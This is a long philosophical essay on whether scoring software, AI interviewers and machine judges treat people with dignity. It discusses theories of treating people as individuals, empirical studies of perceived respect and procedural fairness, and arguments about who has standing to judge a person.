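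A loan score works similarly. Suppose a bank records ten yes-or-no traits for every borrower, such as whether they own their home or have ever missed a payment. A woman applies for a loan, and the bank finds 1,000 past borrowers who match her on all ten traits, 700 of whom repaid. Her score is 0.7, and the bank rejects her because it requires 0.75. (Real models usually weight the traits instead of looking for exact matches, but the score is still based on how similar people behaved.) The 0.7 is the share of the 1,000 borrowers who repaid, and doesn't settle whether she would. If the bank rejects another 1,000 people like her, about 700 of them would have repaid.

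### What "as an individual" could mean

The first premise is much vaguer. It can't literally forbid treating people as numbers. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, recalls Miné Okubo, whose family was given the number 13660 when the United States interned Japanese Americans in 1942. But Beeghly also grades undergraduates anonymously, under labels such as "Student 61", so that their teacher's opinion of them doesn't unfairly affect their grades.

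If the premise forbids any use of information about groups, it rules out the points table that rejected the job applicant, which presumably rewards a degree because people with degrees have tended to do well. But it also rules out the judgment of an officer with full discretion who values the applicant's degree for that reason. The bank couldn't even count the borrower's own repayments, because they are only informative if people who repaid before tend to repay again. Beeghly calls this the problem of absurdity. A lost child in a supermarket who runs to someone in a uniform for help judges a stranger by apparent group membership, and it's hard to believe that she has wronged anybody.

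The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed a more workable standard in 2011: one person treats another as an individual if and only if they take into account all the relevant information, statistical or not, that is reasonably available to them. The software with the points table fails this standard too if the applicant's covering letter explained her three years out of work and the table had no place for the explanation. So does an officer who uses the same table, or one who has full discretion but only skims the letter. A bank that relies on the loan score of 0.7 treats the borrower as an individual if the ten traits were all the relevant information reasonably available to it, but not if it also held twelve years of her account statements and ignored them.

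Suppose a bank knows that people in the borrower's postcode default more often than others, but leaves postcodes out of its model. Under this standard, the bank fails to treat her as an individual because it ignores relevant information, unless "relevant" means more than "predictive". This is odd, because people who complain of being treated as a number usually want such information left out. Beeghly adds the case of a man brought up in a sect that kept him from learning anything good about gay people. He sees gay protesters from a bus and thinks they are degenerate. The standard may imply that he treated them as individuals, since no better information was reasonably available to him.

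In *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, Munch and Knudsen discuss a more basic objection from the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson. He objects that Lippert-Rasmussen describes a general duty to be careful with evidence instead of a particular way of wronging people. An engineer who ignores half the readings from a bridge fails in the same duty but does not disrespect the bridge.

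Eidelson's own account, first set out in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), permits generalising about people but requires respect for their role in shaping their own lives. It has two conditions, which Beeghly quotes in full. The character condition requires anyone judging a person to give reasonable weight to evidence of how she has used her autonomy to shape her life, if that evidence is available and relevant. The agency condition requires that judgements about her choices not disparage her capacity to make them for herself.

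Suppose the job applicant spent her three years out of work nursing her father and taught herself accounting in the evenings. A table that subtracts points for the gap regardless of what she did during it fails the character condition, whether a person or a machine applies it. Points for years of experience are easier to defend, because she chose those jobs and did the work. Similarly, two banks could both give the borrower a score of 0.7, one using ten facts about how she has handled money and the other using her age, her postcode and eight facts about her family. If the second bank could have looked at how she handles money but didn't, only the first has treated her as an individual.

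The agency condition is less of an obstacle to scoring than it may seem. Beeghly imagines a party guest who expects her to pick up a baby because she is a woman. If the guest thinks that biology leaves women no choice, this denies her a say. If the guest only thinks that women tend to love babies, she remains free not to pick it up. A score of 0.7 is also a claim about a tendency. The Prindle Institute (2026), an American ethics centre, published an article questioning how an algorithm can treat people as free when it relies on their behaviour being predictable. But someone who lends money to a friend because the friend has always paid it back also relies on predictability, and the friend will probably take it as a compliment.

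It's harder to tell which facts about a person reflect her choices. *Beyond "Fairness"* (Sabera, 2025) discusses COMPAS, a risk tool used in many American courts, which asks how often defendants feel discouraged and who their associates are. Someone who grew up in a poor area with a lot of crime is more likely to feel discouraged and to have friends with criminal records, even though both may look like matters within her control. Similarly, the applicant's career gap may reflect her family's circumstances more than what she wanted to do with her life, if nobody else could look after her father.

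Munch and Knudsen doubt that autonomy is the right notion, since locking someone up violates their autonomy without overlooking anything individual about them. They say instead that people should take due notice of each other as agents with their own beliefs, desires and intentions. For a single applicant, this leads to much the same result as Eidelson's account. Both accounts are more demanding than a rule to use all the evidence, and neither mentions machines.

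### Evidence that people object to this

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked 19 people in a British city to think aloud about 15 invented cases each. In every case a computer had decided against someone, for example by refusing them a loan or promotion or freezing their bank account. The title comes from a participant who also objected that the decision ignored the man's actual ability. Another said that a lender should judge a woman by her own ability to repay, not by the characteristics of others who had failed to repay.

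Not everyone in the study minded. One participant thought that a computer could be "statistically fair" as long as its inferences were accurate. Another accepted that a man with existing debts was refused a loan, because the man had already "proven" unable to pay them back. That participant's view was close to Eidelson's, since the judgement relied on the man's own conduct.

Binns and his co-authors then tested online whether the style of explanation affected how just people found such decisions. One style listed how much each factor had counted, another said what would have had to be different, a third described a similar past customer, and a fourth gave statistics for people of the same age, sex or income. The style made little difference among 325 people who each saw only one style, or no explanation, across twelve cases, but it mattered among 65 others who saw all four styles applied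 to the same refusal. They found the refusal least just when the explanation described a similar customer, and the gap was most consistent when compared with the explanation of what would have had to be different.

In one of the cases, a driver called Sarah doesn't qualify for the cheapest car insurance, and the insurer tells her about Claire, a customer with similar habits who had an accident the following year. People may dislike this explanation for reasons other than that it openly judges Sarah by somebody else. Explanations based on demographic statistics also openly judge her by other people, and they did not do badly as consistently. A single comparison is also weak evidence, and it gives Sarah nothing she could change. Every decision in the study came from a computer, so nobody knows whether people would have minded less if a human underwriter had brought up Claire.

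*When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) compared humans with algorithms in four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation. People saw an algorithm's decisions about staff as less fair than identical decisions by humans because they thought the algorithm was reductive, leaving out context and qualities that are hard to count. Harmon told Michigan Ross, a business school, that people think machines are more consistent than humans but can never really "know" us.

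This is better evidence than the European surveys offer, because the decision stayed the same and only the decision-maker changed. It still doesn't isolate a dignity objection. Participants assumed that the algorithm used less accurate information, so they may have been objecting to likely errors. As in the surveys, they may also have pictured a human who could use discretion.

In medicine, psychologists have studied a similar belief called uniqueness neglect, people's worry that a machine will overlook what is particular to them. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) reports experiments in which people were less willing to use automated health care and would pay less for it. The resistance was stronger in people who saw themselves as more unique. It disappeared when the care was described as personalised or when the machine only supported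 a human's decision.

The resistance also disappeared when the patient was somebody else. This is a problem for the dignity objection, because if processing people as averages disrespects them, it disrespects strangers too. Someone who objects only on their own behalf is more likely to be afraid of getting the wrong treatment, though people may just care less about a stranger's dignity than about their own. *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (2020), a reply to critics by the same three researchers, explains that people weigh their resistance against other considerations. A machine with enough other advantages could presumably overcome it.

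Purcell and Bonnefon, in *Humans Feel Too Special for Machines to Score Their Morals*, found something similar about character. They asked 446 people in Britain about using AI to measure traits such as bravery or sexism. Around four in ten found this unacceptable and 26% found it acceptable. Those who expected better measurements were more willing to accept them. Purcell and Bonnefon then sorted about 500 Americans into sixteen moral profiles by whether they scored high or low on care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Each participant saw an unlabelled bar chart of how common the profiles were and guessed which bar was theirs. Most (88%) thought their profile was rarer than it was, and paying another group for correct guesses didn't remove the error. In a final study of 506 people, many expected AI to be worse at measuring unusual profiles, and those who expected this most strongly also tended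 to think it would be worse at measuring their own.

Purcell and Bonnefon conclude that people feel too special for machines to score. That may be right, but the 88% probably overstates how special they feel. Most people belong to the common profiles, so even participants who picked a bar at random would guess too low more often than too high. Sixteen profiles are also very few. Two people can score high on loyalty when one is loyal to her family and the other to his football club, and a person who shares a profile with many others may still be right that it leaves out most of what matters about her. The resistance seems to be mainly about accuracy, since people objected less when they expected more accurate scores.

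People may also change how they present themselves when they expect a machine to assess them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college and were told that either an AI or a human would assess how they approached a task. Those who expected the AI said they would be more analytical (6.00 on a seven-point scale, against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). They also believed that an AI would give more weight to analytical qualities than a human would. A pilot in which 278 people applied for an event planner job on the freelancing site Upwork found a smaller difference in the same direction.

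These results don't show that anyone felt insulted. Candidates also adapt to what they think a human interviewer wants. But if the job applicant leaves her intuition and warmth out of her application because she expects software to ignore them, even a system that would have counted them in her favour can't do so. Goergen and his co-authors note that her expectation may be wrong, as AI is getting better at interpreting emotion and intuition.

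### Humans generalise too

*Differences that make a difference* gives the hypothetical example of an ambitious young woman whose prospective employer suspects that she will give up work to raise children, which she has never considered doing. "Don't judge me by my group!", she says. She could make the same objection to any human recruiter, and the same work describes profiling as a universal feature of human thinking. *Fairness in Machine Learning* reports the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's view that even decisions that seem to consider the individual are really generalisations. A test score sorts people into groups, as smoking status does, although it feels more personal.

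This is a strong objection, and it defeats the second premise as a claim about machines in particular. An officer who reads the covering letter and warms to it is also drawing on applicants they have met before. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, observes that people who want human judgement in automated systems often assume that each case needs assessing on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. No officer can avoid generalising completely. But an officer with discretion can notice that the usual conclusion from a career gap doesn't hold for a woman who spent it nursing her father and learning accounting, whereas the table makes no allowance for this. That is a reason to prefer (a) to (c), and equally a reason to prefer (a) to (b), where a human applies the table.

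Machines can make a bad generalisation harder to escape. If one officer misjudges the applicant, she can try another agency. But Orwat (2024), in *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity*, warns that many companies or administrations may use the same system, so she could face the same mistake at each of them. That would do her more harm, but it wouldn't by itself be a new kind of disrespect.

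### More data

Defenders of scoring can also say that software treats people as individuals better than humans do, because it can take in more about each person. Suppose the bank adds an eleventh trait, whether a borrower has saved something every month for five years. Of the 1,000 borrowers who matched our applicant on the first ten traits, 500 saved regularly, and 450 of those repaid, compared with 250 of the other 500. Her score changes from 0.7 to 0.9 if she saved regularly, which gets her the loan, or to 0.5 if she didn't.

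The bank can't keep narrowing the group until only she is left. Ten yes-or-no traits allow 1,024 combinations and thirty allow more than a billion, so it would soon run out of past borrowers who match her exactly. She hasn't taken out this loan yet, so a group with only her in it would have no repayment rate for it, and the score has to be based on other people however narrow the categories become.

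Jorgensen cites the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt's point that statistical methods allow highly tailored decisions, but replies that "Personalization is not the point." She objects that a risk score treats a man according to how others like him behaved, not how he has acted. She would allow predictive tools in criminal law only if the factors they use are public and within people's control, and if any burdens that people can't avoid are fairly shared or outweighed by benefits to those same people. Sabera thinks this concedes too much, because punishment should follow what a person has done, and no prediction can show that.

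Neither argument applies easily to the bank. A court that lengthens a sentence because of a score punishes someone for what others did, whereas a bank that refuses a loan isn't punishing anyone. Some legal philosophers think the state must presume that its citizens are law-abiding, out of respect for their autonomy, but a bank has no similar duty to presume that a stranger will repay.

Extra data answers the complaint that the system left out relevant information. It answers Eidelson's complaint only if the new information reflects the borrower's own choices, as regular saving does but a more precise postcode doesn't. Many people may be satisfied just by being told that a system is personalised, if Longoni's finding about medical care holds elsewhere.

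But collecting the data can violate dignity in another way. Orwat cites a 1969 decision in which Germany's constitutional court held that it is incompatible with human dignity for the state to register and catalogue people in their entire personality. A bank that knew everything about the borrower might fully meet Lippert-Rasmussen's standard, but she could reasonably prefer the bank that knew only ten things about her. Orwat would resolve this dilemma by letting people control the data and profiles about them.

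### Software that reads the whole file

The second premise fits a scoring model much better than it fits a language model. Jorgensen sets aside systems that decide a case on the total evidence, saying they present "very different problems". If the agency gives the whole file to a language model and asks whether the applicant is suitable, the model can count in her favour that she nursed her father and taught herself accounting. It doesn't need to look up how a thousand similar applicants turned out. Its assessment of her letter depends on patterns in text that other people wrote, but an officer's judgement also depends on other people.

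A system like this could meet both of Eidelson's conditions, but each system needs to be tested. If a model processes her whole letter and still marks her down for the gap, she is treated no better than she was under the table. Orwat mentions stereotyping by generative systems that analyse or summarise job applications.

Most of the evidence that people feel reduced by machines, including the experiments of Binns, Longoni and Newman, comes from before such systems were common. Their participants may have pictured something like the points table, perhaps correctly. The belief seems to be fading slowly, if at all, since Goergen's participants still expected an AI to give more weight to analysis than to intuition.

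The argument from statistics has little force against a model that weighs the applicant's choices as carefully as a good officer would. If she knows this and still feels treated as a number, she can't be objecting to generalisation. She may mean that nothing in the process understood what it was reading, or that she never got to speak to anyone.

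## Being heard and treated with respect

Suppose the agency gives the applicant the post after all, and a month later she learns that nobody on the panel listened to her interview. She has no complaint about the result, but she may well feel slighted. She minds the lack of procedural justice, which is the fairness of how a decision is made, as distinct from that of its result.

The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler reviewed the early research on this in a 1988 book. According to *Social Psychology of Procedural Justice*, a short summary of the book, they concluded that people's reactions to authorities often depend more on whether the procedure seemed fair than on the outcome. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) explain this by saying that people look to procedures for information about their social identity, and that a procedure seems fair if it signals that they are full members of the group.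 A judge who lets a tenant finish her story shows that her side counts, even if he then evicts her. Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996) describe the treatment that matters as neutral, benevolent and respectful.

This is close to Waldron's idea of dignity as a high rank that everyone shares, except that the psychologists study what makes people feel they have the rank, and Waldron argues that they do have it. The theory also suggests why it could matter how a machine treats people. The applicant learns more about her standing in society from a rude official than from a rude stranger, because officials act on society's behalf. Software doesn't belong to any group, but the agency that installed it acts for one, and she may take its choice of software as a sign of how the agency regards people like her.

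A simpler explanation is that people want a hearing because it might change the result. MacCoun (2005) considers both explanations in a survey of the field, which had produced more than 600 articles since Lind and Tyler's review. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) accept both in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. Speaking gives people possible influence, but they may find a process fair even when their opinions have little influence on the decision-maker, because being allowed to speak acknowledges them as agents and as members of the community. They have to feel heard, though, so a hearing they see as a sham won't have this effect.

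### Voice, reasons and manners

If the agency lets the applicant explain her three years out of work before it decides, it gives her a voice. If it tells her afterwards why it turned her down, it gives her an explanation. Interpersonal justice is about manner: whether the people or systems that deal with her are polite and treat her with respect and dignity. She could get any of these without the others. A rude officer might listen for an hour and change his mind, while a charming letter might contain no reasons at all. (Some researchers use "interactional justice" for manners and explanations together.)

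Software can supply the outward form of all of them by recording her account of the career gap, listing the points she lost, and using polite wording. But Chen and colleagues note that an explanation must seem both adequate and sincere to satisfy the losers, who ask for reasons more often than winners do. It's not obvious what sincerity would mean in a points table.

### Asking whether a machine treated you with dignity

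Organisational psychologists use a questionnaire that Jason Colquitt published in 2001 to measure whether people feel heard and treated with respect. In one item, respondents rate how far the decision-maker treated them "with dignity", from 1 ("to a small extent") to 5 ("to a large extent"). In *AI Decision Making with Dignity*, Bankins, Formosa and colleagues (2022) put four of Colquitt's items to 446 North American workers. Each worker read up to three short stories in which either a manager or an "AI algorithm" made a decision about the reader's hiring, training, bonus, shifts, promotion or dismissal. The decision went either for or against the reader. In *Medical AI and human dignity*, Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022) did the same with 478 North Americans and medical decisions. In some stories, a health professional or an app diagnosed an anxiety disorder, an eye disease or skin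 cancer, or found nothing. In others, the professional or app gave or refused the reader a kidney or a ventilator.

The table below shows the averages on the items about respect and dignity. An asterisk marks rows where neither study found a statistically significant gap.

| Decision | Human | Machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing, in the reader's favour (Bankins and colleagues) | 3.88 | 3.29 | 0.59 |
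| Staffing, against the reader | 3.06 | 2.92 | 0.14* |
| Illness diagnosed (Formosa and colleagues) | 3.69 | 3.39 | 0.30 |
| No illness diagnosed | 3.55 | 3.14 | 0.41 |
| Kidney or ventilator given | 3.55 | 3.37 | 0.18* |
| Kidney or ventilator refused | 3.06 | 2.80 | 0.26* |

It's not entirely clear what these numbers measure. In the story about training, the manager or algorithm "has analyzed this employee training data", and then the reader learns whether they have a place on the course. Nobody in the story speaks to anyone, so readers had to imagine how the manager behaved, and many presumably thought of a manager they knew.

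Some respondents thought the question made no sense for software. One wrote that an algorithm can't treat people with dignity, but "it also can't treat you with disrespect". About 13% of the themes that Bankins and colleagues identified in the written comments on AI decisions were neutral in this way, compared with 2% to 3% for managers. The scale has no "does not apply" option, so someone who ticks 1 because software can't respect anyone gets the same score as someone who feels deeply insulted. Part of the gap may therefore reflect people's views about what machines are, rather than a feeling of being disrespected.

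Other comments suggest that people based their answers on the result they got. One medical participant wrote, "I felt treated with dignity and respect because I got a good result". The item still makes some sense as a question about the whole procedure, including the employer or hospital that set it up, but a low score doesn't prove that anyone felt an indignity.

### Whether good news closes the gap

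In the staffing study, people felt more respected by the manager than by the algorithm only when the decision went their way. When it went against them, they felt about equally disrespected by both. One possible reason is that a manager's recommendation is also a compliment. A manager who picks someone for a course thinks well of them, but software can pick someone without anybody having an opinion of them. A rejection contains no compliment, so the manager loses this advantage. A manager's rejection may also hurt more in one way, because it comes from somebody who knows the person.

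This is a problem for anyone who bases the dignity objection on a rejected applicant. The same study also gives them some support, because Bankins and colleagues asked whether the decision-maker was treating people as if they were objects. Ratings were higher for the algorithm than for the manager, both for bad news (3.62 against 3.05) and for good news (3.42 against 2.53). People even felt more like objects when an algorithm decided in their favour than when a manager decided against them, although they thought the algorithm had treated them with more respect. This suggests that being treated as an object is not simply the opposite of being treated with respect. Some people may have agreed with the statement about objects only because they think software handles everything as an object.

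The medical results point weakly the other way, with slightly smaller gaps after good news. But it's unclear what counts as good news in a diagnosis. Formosa and colleagues treated having a diagnosis as the favourable result, since it explains the symptoms, while one participant was pleased to hear that they didn't have the disease. Formosa and colleagues conclude that who decides matters more than the outcome in diagnosis, but less in allocating scarce resources. The conclusion about resources seems right, since participants rated the human decision-maker half a point lower for refusing someone a kidney or ventilator. The conclusion about diagnosis is shakier, at least for respect. It depends on the gaps being significant for diagnosis (0.30 and 0.41) but not for resources (0.18 and 0.26), and there were about 700 responses on diagnosis and fewer than 500 on resources. The true gaps could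 easily be the same size.

Respectful treatment made up 24% of the themes in comments on diagnosis, against 8% in those on kidneys and ventilators, apparently because people took questions and scans as a sign that someone or something was taking them seriously. One participant felt respected "because the AI app asked me appropriate questions about my symptoms". Another, whom a human had refused, complained of being "a number in an equation". Judging by these comments, people feel respected when a decision-maker pays attention to their case, and for some this is true even when the decision-maker is an app.

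*Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures* reports a similar pattern for fairness rather than respect. In four online studies, people in the role of applicants thought algorithm-driven recruitment was less fair than recruitment by humans, whether or not an algorithm assisted the humans. The effect persisted regardless of the outcome.

### People who had really met an AI interviewer

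In *What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver*, Chun, De Cremer and colleagues (2024) first surveyed 98 Americans whom an AI had interviewed for a job in the past year and 99 whom a human had interviewed over Zoom. Respondents rated statements about the procedure rather than the decider, such as "The interview treated me with respect", so it matters less whether software can respect anyone. The AI interviews scored 3.91 out of 5 and the human ones 4.61.

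These two groups had applied for different jobs and received offers at different rates. After adjusting for such differences, the AI interview still lowered felt respect by about 0.6 points, while a job offer raised it by 0.5. Chun and colleagues don't report whether the gap was smaller among people who got the job. In their second study, 195 people had met both an AI and a human evaluator in the same application process, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to recall one of them. Felt respect was 0.5 points lower for the AI evaluator (3.80 against 4.30).

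Two further studies used invented performance reviews. In one, 403 people read about a review of either themselves or an employee called Jason, written by either an algorithm or a manager. The algorithm scored 2.59 and the manager 3.53, and the gap was almost as large when the review was about Jason as when it was about the reader. Unlike Longoni's participants, these readers also objected on a stranger's behalf, as we would expect if their concern was dignity.

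The last study replaced the manager with a senior vice president, whom the 198 participants had no reason to imagine as a friendly boss, and the gap fell to 0.45 points. Comparing separate studies is risky, but the smaller gap suggests that some of the respect people miss in an algorithm comes from a relationship with a particular manager. They would also miss it if a remote executive judged them.

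Chun and colleagues largely succeeded in showing that felt disrespect is more than suspicion of bias. The gap in respect remained when they held perceived bias constant, but the gap in perceived bias disappeared when they held respect constant. In the study with the vice president, people felt less respected by the AI without finding it significantly more biased. However, the researchers did not rule out worries about error as an explanation. Most of the gap in respect in that study was associated with a feeling that the evaluation had overlooked people's individual characteristics, the complaint discussed in the previous section, and someone who feels overlooked will usually also expect a mistake.

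The real AI interviews scored nearly 4 out of 5, well above the imagined performance reviews. The comparison is imperfect because an interview differs from a performance review, but it suggests that people who go through the experience may find it less degrading than those who only read about it expect.

### A hearing before a machine judge

Unlike these studies, two experiments by Chen and colleagues on American adults varied whether a person could speak before the decision. In September 2020, 1,710 people read about John Smith, who wanted a refund for a camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a short sentence for manslaughter. In every version, either a human or an algorithm decided against him, with or without a hearing, and by reasoning that was either easy or impossible to follow. The story described both deciders as highly competent. At the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that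 transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. In March 2021, the researchers repeated the bail case with 5,086 people.

On a seven-point scale of procedural fairness, the algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human in the first experiment and 0.58 lower in the second. A hearing and reasoning that people could follow each added about 0.3 points in both experiments. Participants evidently saw some value in a hearing before a machine. In the second, larger experiment, a hearing raised the algorithm's score by 0.23 points and the human judge's by 0.36. That difference could be due to chance, but the first experiment leaned the same way, so a hearing may add a little less when a machine decides.

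A hearing helps both human and machine judges, so giving one to everybody doesn't narrow the gap between them. The gap narrows only if the machine grants a hearing and the human doesn't. Even then, in the larger experiment, the algorithm with a hearing scored about 4.3 and the human without one about 4.6. The machine roughly matched the human only when it offered both a hearing and intelligible reasons and the human offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting" and say it could happen in practice, because many human decisions involve no hearing and machine hearings may be cheaper to provide. John never won in the experiments, so they didn't test whether winning would have closed the gap.

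The researchers then estimated why people thought the algorithm less fair. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, and beliefs about whether the judge understood John's perspective for 12%. Beliefs about whether John felt he had a good chance to speak accounted for only 2%. These estimates count against the idea that people object to machine judges mainly because a machine can't listen. But they rest on strong assumptions that nobody can check. Thoroughness is also ambiguous, because people who want a judge to consider all the facts may want a correct verdict or may think that John deserves the effort. About three tenths of the gap remains unexplained and could reflect a concern for dignity or something else.

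*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 7,651 participants, found that the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even if the human barely looked at it. If people mainly wanted someone to listen to John, such a brief look shouldn't have satisfied them.

### The same words from a machine

The algorithm in John's story could take in speech, but a language model can also hold a conversation. It could ask the applicant about her three years out of work, follow up on what she says about nursing her father, and refer to her answers when explaining the decision. Chen and colleagues (2022) mention doubts that a machine understands what it hears. Some of these rest on a 2017 test in which stray sentences cut the accuracy of reading systems from over 75% to 7%, but that is weak evidence about current models.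 The philosopher John Searle argued earlier that a machine could produce perfect Chinese without knowing what any of it means, and better performance doesn't resolve that doubt.

People's reactions may depend on where they think the words come from. Dorigoni and Giardino (2025), in *The illusion of empathy*, showed 120 people a warm note that a woman called Anna received in hospital, with flowers, from her friend Roberta. Anna had either just had a baby or was dying. Participants rated the note, learned who had written it, and rated it again:

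| Who wrote the note | Respect, before and after | Authenticity, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Roberta | 4.42, then 4.22 | 3.83, then 4.35 |
| ChatGPT, at Roberta's request | 4.42, then 3.40 | 3.78, then 2.08 |
| The florist, at Roberta's request | 4.35, then 3.60 | 3.80, then 2.15 |

The words were the same throughout, so for these participants respect can't have depended on the words alone. But ratings of the note fell almost as much when the florist, a human, had written it as when ChatGPT had. With 40 people per author, the study found no significant difference between the two. Participants seem to have been bothered that Roberta had somebody or something else write "I'm with you with all my heart" for her, which would make any disrespect hers.

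Dorigoni and Giardino also cite research in which people found AI-written messages of empathy more compassionate than human ones. Together, these findings suggest that machines can write suitable words, but that the words lose much of their value when the reader learns the apparent sender didn't write them.

Even if respect requires someone to mean what they say, they need not have written the words themselves. Few people take offence at a printed sympathy card with a verse by a stranger, because the sender chose the card and signed it with them in mind. Similarly, an officer who has read an applicant's file and then sends a standard letter can mean what it says.

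Even when software reads the file and sends the letter, officials can show respect for applicants by insisting that everyone get a chance to reply and honest reasons. A library that builds a ramp shows respect for people in wheelchairs, even though the architect never met them. A machine hearing could show respect in the same way, and an applicant could learn from it that she counts as a full member of society, which Lind and Tyler think people want to know. It can't show that any official considered her individually, because none of them has heard of her. The objector is right that this consideration is missing, but it is only part of what makes a procedure respectful.

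An agency could also send the opposite message with the same software. If it gives human interviews to senior candidates and a chatbot to everyone else, an applicant who gets the chatbot has good reason to feel that she ranks lower, even if the chatbot is polite.

### Curt humans and courteous machines

The comparison so far is with a human who behaves reasonably well, but many don't. The officer handling the applicant's file might have kept her waiting for two hours, interrupted her and sighed at her career gap. Software would do none of this unless someone designed it badly. It can also let her tell her whole story, and explain the same points a fifth time without impatience.

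The written comments in the staffing study give this reply some support. Complaints about a missing explanation were more common when a manager had rejected people (6.3% of themes) than when an algorithm had (2.5%). Respondents also worried more about managers playing favourites than about biased software. Explicit complaints of disrespect were nearly as common after a manager's rejection as after an algorithm's. Dorigoni and Giardino mention research in which people told health chatbots things they held back from human staff, because they were less afraid of stigma.

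Policing is a good example of how far human procedures can fall short. Tyler (2015) describes a model of policing in which people can have their say, officers decide neutrally and treat people with respect, and the public can trust that officers are sincere and mean well. Police forces need such a model because officers don't always behave this way. A machine could meet most of these conditions, but it is doubtful that people could trust it to mean well.

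Still, defenders of machines shouldn't exaggerate how badly humans behave. Participants in Chun's first study rated their human interviewers 4.61 out of 5 for respect, which leaves little room for improvement. But employers want to make a good impression on candidates, and a benefits office has less reason to. None of these studies compared a courteous machine with a rude official, which would be necessary to support the reply. All four of the main studies were also North American, so they can't show how many Europeans would make the trade.

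The reply seems strong for routine decisions. An official who signs hundreds of letters a week gives most people little more than politeness and reasons, and software that was more polite and gave better reasons would probably treat them better. But someone who is about to lose her job or her freedom may also want the decision to come from a person who knows what such a loss is like and has to answer for imposing it.

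## Whether only a human may judge a person

Whether someone who is about to lose her freedom is entitled to a human judge is a question about standing to judge, which means the entitlement to pass judgement on someone, as distinct from the ability to judge correctly. A man who works out that his neighbour robbed the corner shop may be right, but he can't sentence her to six months. A manager who pads his own expenses is badly placed to reproach an employee for doing the same, even if every word of the reproach is true. Some people think that machines are always in this position towards humans. Their argument goes roughly like this:

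1. Judging a person is more than predicting what they will do, because it settles what they deserve.
2. Nobody may rightly do this unless they understand what it is to be in the person's place, are liable to the same kind of judgement, and can answer for the verdict.
3. Machines don't understand this, aren't liable to judgement and can't answer for anything.
4. So no machine may judge a person, however accurate it is.

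If the argument is sound, it explains why the applicant might have to accept a rejection from an officer with a points table, as in (b), but not the same rejection from software, as in (c). Complaints about generalising and bad manners could not explain that difference.

### Deserving and predicting

A court might be certain that a burglar will steal again and still have to release him, because he has served the sentence he deserved. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the philosopher Tasioulas (2024) gives the example of Lex Machina, software that apparently predicts the outcome of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do. It uses data on more than 100,000 past cases, including the names of the judges and law firms and the value of the claims. The name of a claimant's law firm may be an excellent predictor of whether the claim will fail, but it isn't a reason to reject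 the claim.

So the first premise is right about criminal sentences but wrong about most of what computers decide. A tax office calculates what someone owes, not what they deserve, and a bank that scores a borrower is estimating how risky the loan is, not judging her character. Allocating shifts or daycare places doesn't involve judging what anyone deserves as a person either. The premise therefore gives no reason to object to software in any of these cases. Hiring falls somewhere in between. People say that a post should go to the candidate who merits it, but they usually mean the one who would do the job best, which is a prediction. By contrast, a dismissal for misconduct or a school's finding that a pupil cheated is clearly a judgement of the person.

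Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, draws the line differently, around decisions that have very high stakes and that somebody already has a duty to make with care, such as a judge's duty to a defendant or a doctor's to a patient. This includes refusing to pay for a life-saving treatment, which has nothing to do with desert, and presumably excludes a parking fine, which does. I expect more people would agree with Susienka's list than with one based on desert. But it changes the argument, because the reason for wanting a human is then that the decision is grave, not that it is a verdict on someone.

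### Understanding the other person's place

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made an early version of the case from understanding in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). His colleague John McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered that there was nothing. Weizenbaum found the question itself obscene. He granted that computers could make judicial decisions, some of them correct, but thought the decisions would still rest on a basis no human should accept, because a computer's intelligence would always be alien to human concerns.

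Susienka argues that AI has no body like ours, no self-consciousness and no emotions, and doesn't share the vulnerability that can give rise to compassion. When a judge sends someone to prison for life, somebody should "bear the moral weight" of the decision by endorsing this sentence for this person while aware of what it will do to the person's life. Susienka thinks we should feel something when making such a decision. If nobody bears its weight, the defendant doesn't get the respect we owe each other as moral agents, even if every expert agrees with the sentence.

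The argument for a judge who understands is supposed to hold however accurate the machine is, so the objector has to say that understanding matters even when it makes no difference to the verdict. It isn't enough to say that understanding makes a judge more accurate, for example because a judge who knows how fear works is less likely to mistake a frightened witness for a liar.

Suppose a judge feels nothing for anybody. She has learned from books and thirty years in court what prison does to people, she applies the law with great care, and her sentences are as fair as any colleague's. Many of us would find her chilling, and some defendants would prefer another judge. It's much harder to believe that all her sentences are illegitimate and that the people she sentenced have a right to a new trial. If they don't, then feeling the weight of a decision is a virtue in a judge, not a requirement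 for being entitled to judge. The objector can reply that she at least knows what it is to lose things she cares about. That may be true, but that understanding is a fairly weak basis for a right to imprison people.

Human judges often have little more than this in practice. A judge who grew up in comfort may have no idea what it is like to choose between rent and food, and very few judges have been in prison. They have to rely on imagination and on what people tell them. Tasioulas thinks humans can interpret each other better because they share a human nature. This is surely part of the answer, but it counts for less the more two people's lives differ.

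### Being liable to the same judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that judgement in a democracy is legitimate partly because those who judge could also be judged. A juror who convicts a man of theft, for example, could be on trial for theft next year. This "role-reversibility" gives judging a sense of "there but for the grace of god", and it makes the verdict a product of self-rule, since the people who live under the law apply it to each other. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their main example of role-reversibility is the criminal jury. They don't claim that anyone invented juries for this reason, but they think it explains some of the institution's core features.

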